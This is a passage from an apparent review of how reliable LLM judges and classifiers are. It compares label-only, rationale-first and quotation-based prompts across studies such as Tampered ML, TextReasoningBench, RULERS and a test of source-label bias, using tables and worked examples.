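These figures can't be used to compare prompts with and without a rationale, because all the judges had the same comparison prompt. Norman and colleagues don't give its wording, but the published records include free-form reasoning for each verdict, so the judges apparently wrote some reasons. Qwen 3 8B had its built-in thinking turned off, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was allowed only 128 tokens for it. Most of the difference between the two is probably due to the models themselves, but this setting may have contributed.

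More recent results also depend on how close the answers are. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which used fairly simple comparisons, LLM judges released in 2026 repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts and showed no position bias. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original research design from a flawed version, and many still picked the original when the two were shown in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost never reversed its verdicts in Norman and colleagues' tests, showed one of the clearest order effects.

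Long reasoning can make a verdict more robust, but the order of the two designs also affected the reasoning itself. *Tampered ML* reports that, on items a model got right in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and were less confident when the original design came second.

### Asking for reasons from a model that has already reasoned

Writing an explanation before the verdict may still reduce reversals in models that already reason internally, at least when the two answers clearly differ. The closest evidence is the SAGE results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both trained to reason before answering. On easy pairs, the explanation cut R1's reversal rate from 14.2% to 11.5% and Gemini's from 8.2% to 7.2%, smaller improvements than for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. On hard pairs, it lowered R1's rate by 1.7 percentage points and raised Gemini's by 0.6. The paper doesn't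 report how much internal reasoning either model did.

R1's improvement is a little odd if the model had already reached its verdict in its private reasoning. The prompts may have changed the private reasoning too. A model told to output only a verdict may treat the task as simple and reason less about it. In that case, the visible explanation would not contribute to the improvement, and a verdict-only prompt with a higher reasoning setting would work just as well.

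Separating the effect of thinking from that of a requested explanation would take four versions of the test, with thinking on or off and with or without the explanation, run on the same pairs in both orders. Feng and colleagues varied the explanation and Jayarao and colleagues varied the thinking, but neither study varied both. Recording the length of the private reasoning in each version would show whether asking for an explanation makes the model think for longer. Until someone does this, letting people check the verdict is a stronger reason to ask a reasoning model for a rationale than making the verdict consistent.

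## Sorting texts into categories

Asking a language model for its reasons before it sorts texts into categories often changes its accuracy only slightly, and in several experiments it made the labels worse. Clear rules about when each label applies tend to help more. There is much less evidence on whether giving reasons first makes labels more consistent, because most classification studies measured only how well the model's labels matched people's.

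### Labels have no middle value

Suppose the shop also wants to pass threats on to its security staff, and a customer posts this:

> Wonderful packaging. Maybe I'll come round and smash six of your glasses, so we're even.

The possible labels are "threat" and "no threat", with nothing in between, so a small change in the model's probabilities can flip the label. By contrast, when a judge's severity ratings vary between 3 and 4, 3.5 is a reasonable summary, and the wrong number is off by only one point. The shop can't average labels from repeated runs, but it can take a majority vote or have a person read the post when the split is close.

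Suppose ten label-only runs produce "no threat" seven times and "threat" three times. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 21 agree on "no threat" and 3 agree on "threat", so the pairwise agreement is 24/45, or 0.53. The shop then asks for a rationale first, and most of the rationales focus on the word "smash". Nine runs now produce "threat" and one produces "no threat", which raises the agreement to 36/45, or 0.80. But if everyone on the staff reads the post as a joke, the majority label has changed from right to wrong.

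Adding a sentence to the codebook, which defines each label and explains how to apply it, could settle the case: "Sarcastic or exaggerated remarks are not threats unless they name a person or a date." With that rule in the prompt, a model asked only for a label might well choose "no threat" every time. A more cautious shop could adopt the opposite rule and count any mention of damage as a threat, even as a joke. Reasoning about the post won't reveal which rule the shop prefers.

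### Early results on sentiment

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) gave early grounds to doubt that reasoning would help models label texts. It pooled published comparisons of chain of thought with direct answers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped a lot with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, direct answers were almost as accurate as chain of thought unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

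An earlier experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), found that explanations could make a model less accurate at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The model was correct 92% of the time when it gave only a label, 88% when it explained the label afterwards and 85% when it explained first. The explanations were unusual because the model had to score how much each word contributed to the sentiment. The more complicated instructions were probably part of the problem, since more than half of the drop in accuracy occurred even when the explanation came after the label, too late to influence it.

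Two studies found little effect in either direction. Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025) report a minimal effect on sentiment labels in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) reports marginal gains for open models on sentiment and toxicity.

*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) tested three models on toxicity, sentiment, attitudes to rumours and the framing of news. Asking for an explanation made the models more likely to follow the prompt's instructions. The paper also reports that changing the prompt can change how often a model uses each label, which matters to a researcher estimating what share of posts are toxic.

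### Financial news with four prompts

*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) compared label-only, label-first and rationale-first prompts on the same 4,845 sentences from financial news. Five to eight people who knew about finance had labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, according to how they expected it to affect the share price.

The table gives macro-F1 for sentences on which all annotators agreed and for those on which only 50% to 65% did. F1 for a label is high only if the model finds most of the texts that deserve the label and rarely gives it to others. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

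| Model | Annotators | Label-only | Label-first | Short rationale first | Long rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unanimous | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4o | Divided | 0.561 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.505 |
| GPT-4.1 | Unanimous | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4.1 | Divided | 0.552 | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.534 |
| o3-mini | Unanimous | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| o3-mini | Divided | 0.504 | 0.542 | 0.482 | 0.506 |

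GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did best when they gave only a label. Giving a short rationale lowered GPT-4.1's macro-F1 most on the sentences that people found easiest, by 0.114, compared with 0.048 on the sentences that people disagreed about.

With a label-only prompt, the reasoning model o3-mini did about as badly on the unanimous sentences as GPT-4.1 did after writing a long rationale. The label-first prompt gave o3-mini its best results, even though the model reasoned privately before giving a label under every prompt. The order of the visible output can't explain this, so the wording of the request must have made some difference.

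Most of the mistakes were neutral sentences that the models labelled positive. When GPT-4.1 wrote a short rationale first, it labelled 47.4% of all sentences positive, up from 38.7%, compared with 28.2% in the human labels. It also missed fewer of the positive sentences. The rationale seems to have lowered the model's threshold for calling a sentence positive, much as writing reasons first shifted the whole scale when OpenAI models scored dialogues.

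For example, o3-mini labelled a neutral sentence positive because it took a company's presence in a few US towns as a sign of growth. Annotators usually counted even a 1% rise in sales as positive, but models that reasoned at length sometimes called it neutral or negative on the grounds that such a small rise meant little. Vamvourellis and Mehta point out that this reasoning is economically sound. It still counts as an error because the task was to match the annotators' quick judgements.

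They call this pattern "overthinking" and add that accuracy fell as the outputs grew longer. With the long rationale, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.820 for the shortest fifth of its outputs and 0.490 for the longest. But models may write more about difficult sentences. With the label-first prompt, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 also fell, from 0.773 to 0.697, even though the explanations came after the labels and couldn't affect them. That fall was much smaller, so long reasoning may itself lower accuracy somewhat, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of difficulty.

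The study does not report agreement across repeated runs. GPT-4o gave three different labels under the four prompts to one sentence that had been unanimously labelled positive, but without repeats it is impossible to know how many different labels a single prompt would have produced.

### Irony, sarcasm and newer models

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) is a larger comparison that covers newer models and more kinds of label. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, on classifying news stories by topic, questions by type, and film reviews by sentiment, and on detecting irony and sarcasm in tweets. The evaluation sets ranged from 500 to 7,600 texts. The label-only prompt listed the labels without defining them, and the rationale-first prompt added "Let's think step by step". Guo and colleagues ran each version five times at temperature 0.9.

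Each cell gives the average macro-F1, in per cent, for label-only and then for rationale-first:

| Model | Topic | Question type | Sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 → 86.7 | 92.6 → 92.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 85.9 → 86.0 | 75.0 → 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 | 83.6 → 86.9 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 71.5 → 76.4 | 53.7 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 → 84.7 | 85.8 → 86.1 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 79.3 → 74.8 | 67.0 → 64.9 |
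| Qwen3 8B | 78.3 → 83.9 | 81.8 → 76.0 | 92.9 → 90.6 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 32.0 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 → 81.5 | 82.9 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.9 | 70.2 → 62.0 | 62.1 → 52.2 |

Asking for a rationale first made almost no difference for GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the comparison. It helped DeepSeek-V3.2 on nearly every task and hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash on irony and sarcasm. On those two tasks, Qwen3 8B gained more than 20 points, while the same-sized Llama 3.1 8B lost 8 to 10.

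The accuracy figures for sarcasm suggest why the small models moved in opposite directions. The four small models' accuracy ranged from 28.6% to 77.5% when they gave only a label, and from 50.1% to 58.6% when they reasoned first. A model that is right less than a third of the time when choosing between two labels must lean heavily towards the wrong one. Perhaps each model had its own threshold for calling a tweet sarcastic, and reasoning moved all of them towards a similar one. That would raise the accuracy of a model that started with a bad threshold and lower the accuracy of one that started with a good threshold. Counting how often each model used each label would test this.

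Reasoning first sometimes brought out a meaning that the model had missed. One model labelled "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" as not ironic, but corrected this when it reasoned first. In another case, a model correctly put "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" in the category "human", but moved it to "description" after reasoning. The second answer is understandable, since the question does ask for a description. The dataset puts questions like this under "human", but the prompt didn't include that rule.

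Guo and colleagues also report how much macro-F1 varied across the five runs. In 32 of the 45 combinations of model and task, it varied more with the rationale than without. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that true-or-false verdicts were most repeatable when the prompt asked for a score alone. However, the differences in Guo and colleagues' results were usually well under a point. They also don't report agreement on individual texts, and F1 can stay stable while the labels change. With two possible labels, if one run mislabels ten posts out of 100 and the next mislabels ten different posts, both are 90% accurate but they disagree on 20 posts.

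### Labels from rules and labels from impressions

Some labels follow from a rule with several steps. For example, a codebook could define a threat as a post that announces harm, identifies a target and isn't obviously exaggerated, and a model could check these conditions one by one in its rationale. Other labels depend on an overall impression, such as whether a review sounds favourable. If written reasons help by supplying intermediate results, as they do in arithmetic, they should help with rule-based labels and do little for impression-based ones.

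The sentiment results fit this prediction, since reasons mostly made no difference or did harm. Irony and sarcasm don't fit it well. They also depend on impressions, but the largest gains in Guo and colleagues' tests were on these tasks, as were some of the largest losses.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) also seems at first to support the distinction. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 300 items from each of five datasets, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The explanations were passages copied from the text. One task, deciding whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack, is largely a matter of impression. Another, deciding from a scientific article whether one treatment beat another, requires finding the right comparison and reading its result. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

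| Task and model | Label-only | Label-first | Rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks, GPT-4 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Personal attacks, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Comparing treatments, GPT-4 | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| Comparing treatments, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |

Explanations improved accuracy on the treatments but not on the personal attacks. Most of the gain on treatments also appeared when the label came first, so that part can't have come from steps the model wrote before deciding. The rationale-first figures also exclude replies without a valid quotation. For GPT-4 on the treatments, this removed 40% of the articles, and the 88.8% accuracy is based on the remaining 179. If those articles were easier than average, the figures overstate the gain. The losses on personal attacks are small. GPT-4's drop from 77.7% to 74.3% amounts to about ten comments.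 The study measured only accuracy and did not check whether the model gave the same labels when asked again.

*Introducing HALC* (Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf, 2025) provides better support. It studied which parts of a prompt work well together by having the open model Mistral NeMo decide whether each of 100 German news comments discussed climate change, and whether it discussed a climate movement. The researchers combined eight prompting techniques in every sensible way, which gave 864 prompts for the first label and 648 for the second. When a prompt asked for a justification, the justification came before the label.

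On average, asking for a justification lowered Krippendorff's alpha between the model and the human coders by 0.03 to 0.04. Yet 40 of the 41 prompts that reached an acceptable alpha of 0.67 included a justification. Two thirds of all the prompts did, so chance alone would have put one in about 27 of the 41. All but one of the 41 also listed detailed indicators for the category. Justifications may therefore help when the prompt gives the model specific indicators to check, and otherwise do nothing or make things worse. (The evidence is thin, since Reich and colleagues found the best prompts on the same 100 comments that they used to measure them.)

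Reich and colleagues also ran 100 of the prompts 50 times each on the climate change label. The prompts that agreed best with the human coders also varied least from run to run. Like the spread of F1, this variation was calculated for the whole set of comments. They don't report whether prompts that asked for a justification varied less than those that didn't.

### Adding a rule or asking for steps

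*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared rules and reasoning more directly, using yes-or-no labels from 14 published political science studies. The labels covered subjects such as negative campaigning and fiscal policy, with 100 texts for each. Seven open models labelled every text under 64 prompts, one for each combination of six components.

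Explicit classification rules raised the models' agreement with three human coders by about 3.1 percentage points on average. Telling the models to reason step by step raised it by about 0.6 points, less than standardising the wording of the labels did (1.6 points). These figures are averages over all the other prompt components, so they don't show whether step-by-step reasoning helped more when the prompt also contained the rules. The 64 prompts include step-by-step reasoning with and without the rules, and comparing the two would be a good test of whether the distinction between rules and impressions matters.

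Rewriting a vague codebook had a much larger effect. For a label about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, said what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Alpha between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Nakamura and colleagues did the human coding themselves, so having written the new rules may have helped them agree. Most of the recent models, which had no such advantage, also agreed better with the humans, several with alphas of 0.54 to 0.64. Two older small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

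### Which texts change labels

Nakamura and colleagues also counted how many texts changed label at least once in ten runs at temperature 1. Labels changed more often on texts that divided the human coders. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the label changed on 11% of the texts on which the coders were unanimous and 41% of those on which they were split. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 13% and 31%. The study didn't compare runs with and without reasoning.

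Changing the prompt had a similar effect. On the tasks where the coders agreed more overall, GPT-OSS would give different labels under two prompts picked at random from the 64 on about 4% of the texts the coders labelled unanimously and 17% of the others. Some disagreement is reasonable because the prompts contained different amounts of guidance. But *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that labels also change between prompts with the same meaning, especially when the task calls for interpretation, and that majority voting only partly stabilises them.

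This warning sign was almost absent in Gemma 3 27B, which changed its label on only 0.9% of the texts with unanimous coders and 2.0% of the others. If the shop ran a model like that ten times on the post about smashing glasses, it would probably get the same label every time and see no sign that two careful readers might disagree about the post.

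## Requiring quotations from the text being scored

A model can give a post the same wrong label on every run, so running it again won't show whether the label is right. If the model must also quote the words that support its label, software can check that the post contains them. Crowd workers agreed with each other more when they had to copy out a supporting passage. In the clearest experiment on an LLM judge, requiring quotations brought its scores slightly closer to human scores, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment didn't measure whether quotations made the scores more repeatable.

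### Crowd workers who had to copy out a passage

Search engine developers often pay crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to judge whether web pages are relevant to a query. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues found in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) that these workers agree more when they have to support each judgement with an excerpt. Five workers rated each of 700 pages on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In a second version of the task, five workers per page also had to copy two or three sentences from it.

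The table shows agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table also shows how often the workers matched official judgements from NIST, the US standards institute.

| Measure | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers, two categories | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between workers, three categories | 0.36 | 0.59 |
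| Accuracy of one worker, two categories | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined, two categories | 86% | 92% |

McDonnell and colleagues calculated these figures without using the excerpts, so requiring workers to supply one was enough to improve the ratings. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took only slightly longer with an excerpt (29 seconds) than without one (27 seconds).

The kappas look too high for the accuracies, though. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) also report in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* that a majority vote of five workers without excerpts was right 84% of the time. If single workers were right only 65% of the time, they must often have disagreed, and a plain majority vote on "relevant" or "not relevant" would limit kappa to about 0.43. With excerpts, the limit would be about 0.64. The researchers combined the votes on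 the four-point scale, which loosens these limits, but it would be a strange coincidence for both kappas to be so far above them. The improvement is probably real, since accuracy also rose, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers' main explanation applies only to people. Workers earned five cents per judgement, which gave them a reason to rush, but finding a plausible excerpt for a careless answer takes about as much effort as doing the task properly. A language model processes the whole page whatever the prompt asks for, so requiring an excerpt can't help by preventing it from skipping the page. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that the equal pay may also have driven some slower workers away from the excerpt task. They cite an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017) in which free-form justifications alone did not make workers more accurate, so it may matter that the excerpts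 had to be copied from the text.

*Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a larger follow-up, had less encouraging results. It collected about 25,000 judgements, all with excerpts, and the majority vote matched NIST on only 80% of pages. Some of the mismatches were NIST's mistakes, as the researchers examined 200 of the mismatches and sided with NIST in only about half.

In 11.5% of the judgements, the excerpt came from a different page, which a simple text search can detect. But a search can't show how strongly a genuine excerpt supports a rating. For a query about identifying a Norway spruce, four workers chose excerpts covering the same sentences about the tree's size and its orange-brown shoots. One rated the page "Probably Not Relevant", one "Probably Relevant" and two "Definitely Relevant". They seem to have had different thresholds for relevance. In a side test,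 the majority vote was right 78.1% of the time when workers judged all the pages for one query in a row, compared with 67.3% when they switched between queries, perhaps because staying with one query helped them settle on a threshold.

### One essay through a quotation-based judge

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, an LLM judge that has to quote from the text it scores. The paper tests RULERS on several datasets, including ASAP 2.0, a set of student essays that people scored from 1 to 6.

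RULERS first has a language model turn the human rubric into a checklist, which it then uses unchanged for every essay. For ASAP 2.0, the checklist has 20 items under four traits: position, evidence, organisation and language. The judge scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes supporting words from the essay. The software splits the essay into numbered sentences beforehand, so it can check that each quotation occurs word for word in the sentence the judge cites.

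Hong and colleagues trace one essay through the system. The student argues that people should join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that sent volunteers overseas to help after the Second World War. These are some of the judge's decisions:

| Checklist item | Decision | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | 2 | "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys" |
| Uses relevant evidence from the source | 2 | "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." |
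| Keeps an overall focus | 1 | "for a few different reasons" |
| Controls grammar and spelling | 1 | "oppurtunity of a lifetime" |

The software adds up the decisions for each trait and converts the total to the 1–6 scale. For example, decisions of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 on a trait's five items would total 6 out of a possible 10, and 60% of the way from 1 to 6 is 4. This essay got a 4 each for position and evidence and a 3 each for organisation and language, an average of 3.5. All eight quotations passed the check.

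The last step is calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores to the way people use the scale. Hong and colleagues fit a regression to 200 essays with human scores. It predicts the human score from the trait scores, essay length and signals such as the judge's confidence. A further step matches the spread of the predictions to that of the human scores. This essay's final score was 4, the same as its human score.

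In the prompt that Hong and colleagues print, the judge rates all 20 items before it supplies any evidence. In their sample output, it quotes evidence for each item right after deciding on that item. In both formats, a quotation can't have influenced the decision it supports, though in the second it could affect decisions on later items.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Hong and colleagues measure agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa:

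κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (U − L)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of texts to which the human gave score i and the judge gave score j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the judge's scores were shuffled at random among the texts. U and L are the highest and lowest possible scores. Because the weights are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. The scale is the same as for Fleiss' kappa.

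Suppose the human scores for four essays are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge's are 2, 4, 4 and 5. The average squared difference is 0.25. Pairing every human score with every judge score gives an average squared difference of 2.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.25/2.5 = 0.9. (The divisor (U − L)² cancels out.) A judge that marked every essay one point too high, giving 3, 4, 5 and 6, would have a kappa of 0.71, even though its scores would correlate perfectly with the human ones. Kappa is therefore higher when a judge uses the scale as people do, which is the aim of calibration.

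### What the quotations added

Hong and colleagues removed one part of RULERS at a time to measure how much each contributes, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used ASAP 2.0 as well as SummHF (summaries), DREsS (essays by learners of English) and WebNLG (sentences generated from structured data). The table gives kappa, with standard errors in brackets to show roughly how much kappa would vary with a different sample of texts.

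| Version | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.708 (0.006) | 0.398 (0.031) | 0.529 (0.020) | 0.614 (0.029) |
| No quotations | 0.683 (0.041) | 0.374 (0.026) | 0.509 (0.022) | 0.561 (0.032) |
| No fixed checklist | 0.677 (0.045) | 0.341 (0.031) | 0.506 (0.023) | 0.548 (0.041) |
| No matching of the score spread | 0.657 (0.060) | 0.340 (0.021) | 0.491 (0.023) | 0.504 (0.019) |

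Removing the quotations lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05. On three of the collections, the drop is smaller than or about equal to the standard error of the version without quotations. The drop on WebNLG is clearly larger, but it is only 1.2 times the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since both versions scored the same kind of material, so a text-by-text comparison might give a firmer answer. Quotations may well help a little, since kappa fell on every collection without them, but these figures can't establish it.

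For ASAP 2.0, the errors are about seven to ten times as large for the reduced versions as for the full system, as would be expected if the reduced versions had scored only around 70 to 150 essays instead of the full 7,421. If so, part of the difference could come from the choice of essays.

On average, kappa fell by 0.03 without the quotations, 0.04 without the fixed checklist and 0.06 without matching the score spread. Removing calibration entirely might lower kappa by more than 0.06, because the version without matching kept the regression. The order of these effects is plausible, because Feng and colleagues' judges also became more consistent when they reused one rubric, but the errors are too large to be sure of it.

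None of these parts explains why RULERS did so well on essays. Hong and colleagues applied the same calibration to a judge that gave each text one score. RULERS still led it by 0.166 on ASAP 2.0 and 0.184 on DREsS, but by only 0.033 on SummHF and 0.053 on WebNLG. Essay length might account for some of the gap, since people often give longer essays higher marks. RULERS's regression could use length, while the simpler judge's regression had only the score. Giving both regressions the length would show whether it contributes to the gap.

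Another system in the same study, AutoScore, extracts the relevant parts of a text before scoring it. Without calibration, it agreed with human scores more closely than direct scoring did in only four of 16 combinations of model and collection. AutoScore also differs from direct scoring in other ways, but extracting evidence first doesn't guarantee better scores.

### Rewording the rubric

Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the rubric or reworded it without changing its meaning, and RULERS's kappa stayed fairly stable. But they tested the system as a whole, so the result doesn't show that quotations stabilise scores. They credit the fixed checklist and the calibration, and they saw a weaker form of this stability in a judge that required no quotations but adjusted its scores afterwards.

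The fixed checklist removes variation between essays only after a model has written it, and a second attempt can produce a different checklist. Hong and colleagues generated the checklist three times for each collection. It always had 20 items, but for SummHF the number that called for a quotation from a single sentence varied widely (mean 11.7, standard deviation 7.2). They don't report whether the different checklists led to different scores.

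They ran all their judging at temperature 0 and don't report how closely scores from repeated runs agreed. A test of whether quotations affect consistency would run the judge several times both with and without them, using the same checklist, and compare the scores essay by essay.

### What a quotation check proves

A successful check proves that the quoted words are in the text, which matters because models don't always quote accurately. GPT-4 failed to give a valid quotation for 40% of the scientific articles in Elbakian and Carton's tests. However, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports that a search for 21 quotations a model had picked from research data found all of them word for word.

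The check doesn't prove that the quoted words are relevant to the criterion, that they represent the rest of the text, or that they determined the score. A second model could assess relevance, but its judgment might not be reliable either. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether extracted passages were enough to support the outcome of a court case. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly only fair, and that estimate was unreliable because it was based on 30 documents. Showing that the quoted words determined the score would take an experiment, such as deleting them and scoring the text again.

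Accurate quotations from the Seagoing Cowboys essay can easily support different scores. Under the official rubric, an essay with adequate evidence and some language errors gets a 4, while one with inadequate evidence or accumulated errors gets a 3.

| Score | Quotation | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." | The student uses the source to support the claim. |
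| 4 | "I strongly encourage you to join" | The conclusion returns to a clear position. |
| 3 | "you will meet lots of people" | This reason is thin and needs development. |
| 3 | "oppurtunity of a lifetime" | Spelling errors run through the essay. |

All four quotations would pass the check. One sentence could support both scores, since "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys" states a clear position and misspells two words. Requiring quotations could make a judge's scores less consistent if it quoted the essay's strengths on one run and the weaknesses on the next. If it always quoted the same passages, its scores might become very consistent while it ignored half the essay.

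A checklist reduces this freedom because the judge has to consider every item. Hong and colleagues' prompt also asks why each trait doesn't deserve one point more or one point less, but doesn't require quotations for those answers. A team worried about one-sided evidence could require them, so that anyone checking the score would see the best case for each alternative score.

### When there is nothing to quote

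Some scores depend on what a text leaves out, which a rater can't quote. The complaint about the smashed glasses mentions no danger to anyone's health, so it doesn't deserve a 5, but it contains no phrase stating that nobody was hurt. Crowd workers had the same difficulty with irrelevant pages. Kutlu and colleagues explain that a single passage can show that a page is relevant, but not that the whole page is irrelevant. Some workers copied a sentence that summed up the page, and others wrote "N/A".

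When a short quotation can't settle a criterion, RULERS lets the judge lower its confidence or flag the essay for a person to review. But the printed prompt still requires a fixed number of quotations for each trait. If an essay has no counterargument, the judge has to quote something else, and the software will accept it as long as the words appear in the essay. A better rule might let the judge answer "not found" and name what it looked for, so that a person could search for it.

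Another solution is to quote from a reference answer, where the missing point does appear. In *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025), lawyers marked the important passages in reference answers to Greek bar exam questions, and the judge checked whether a candidate's answer covered them. *GREEKBARBENCH* measured how closely each judge matched human experts in ranking the models that wrote the answers, and in how confident it was about each ranking. Marking the passages improved this measure for five of seven judges, including GPT-4.1 mini, which rose from 0.723 to 0.856. It lowered the measure for the other two, from 0.819 to 0.749 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.542 to 0.372 for GPT-4.1 nano. Both versions of the prompt included the full reference answer, so the marks mainly showed the judge which parts of it mattered.

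## Fixing the evidence before the verdict

A judge can quote a text accurately and still base its verdict on something else, such as who is supposed to have written the text. One proposed remedy is to have the judge write down its evidence first, forbid changes to it, and derive the verdict from that evidence alone. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that source labels affected small models' verdicts much less under this procedure. They measured robustness to irrelevant changes, not whether repeated runs agreed. The procedure also produced many more ties and differs from the alternatives in several ways, so it isn't clear that fixing the evidence caused the improvement.

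### Equivalent summaries under changing labels

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr) each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main tests, one language model had written both summaries in each pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties.

The judges saw the pairs under four conditions, with the source labels hidden, "true", swapped or meaningless. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program that extracts sentences from the document, although a language model had written both. The meaningless labels were badges that looked credible but carried no information.

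The document, the two summaries and the instructions stayed the same across conditions, and the judges ran at temperature 0. If a judge prefers summary 1 under one set of labels and summary 2 under another, the quality of the writing can't be the reason, because only the labels changed. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same logic with labels such as "human", "expert" and "LLM".

Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries on every trial, so the order may sometimes have changed along with the label. This weakens the argument for individual pairs, but the effect of order should average out over 1,000 pairs.

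### Direct, criteria-guided and locked verdicts

In the direct form, the judge picked the better summary and briefly explained why. The criteria-guided form added an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.

In the locked form, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, supported by quotations or exact references, without giving a verdict. It then used only those notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the totals determined the ranking. Summaries with equal totals, such as 16 out of 20 each, tied.

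These are Gemma's verdicts on the 1,000 pairs, in the order tie / summary 1 / summary 2:

| Labels | Direct | Criteria-guided | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0 / 540 / 460 | 840 / 97 / 63 | 937 / 34 / 29 |
| True | 0 / 1,000 / 0 | 215 / 680 / 105 | 925 / 39 / 36 |
| Swapped | 0 / 800 / 200 | 210 / 683 / 107 | 923 / 39 / 38 |
| Meaningless | 0 / 960 / 40 | 240 / 540 / 220 | 928 / 39 / 33 |

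With the labels hidden, Gemma called most pairs ties in both the criteria-guided and locked forms, as the human checkers had. When labels were shown, most of those ties disappeared in the criteria-guided form, where Gemma usually chose summary 1, but its ratings hardly changed in the locked form. The other judges behaved similarly. With any kind of label showing, all the judges, including Gemma, called 7% to 24% of pairs ties in the criteria-guided form and 82% to 93% in the locked form.

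This is the paper's best evidence for locking. A general tendency to call ties can't fully explain it, because the criteria-guided form was almost as likely to call them until it was given the labels.

The direct form never returned a tie. Its printed prompt allows one, but the paper also describes this form as forced to pick a side. A judge that must choose between two equally good texts can rely only on trivial differences, so a label could easily change its choice. The direct form may therefore have been an unfairly weak baseline.

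### When swapped labels were corrected

In a further test, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then gave a second verdict after being told the true labels. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | Direct | Criteria-guided | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
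| Zephyr 7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals. If each figure comes from 1,000 pairs, the choice of pairs adds an uncertainty of only about 2.5 points either way, too little to explain the gap between the locked form and the others. A bigger worry is that each procedure had only one wording.

The counts from the separate conditions don't support the idea that the high figures come from judges following the label from one summary to the other. In the direct form, Mistral chose summary 1 for all 1,000 pairs under both the true and the swapped labels. If it had judged the pairs afresh with the corrected labels, no verdict would have changed, but 76% changed when the correction came after a first verdict.

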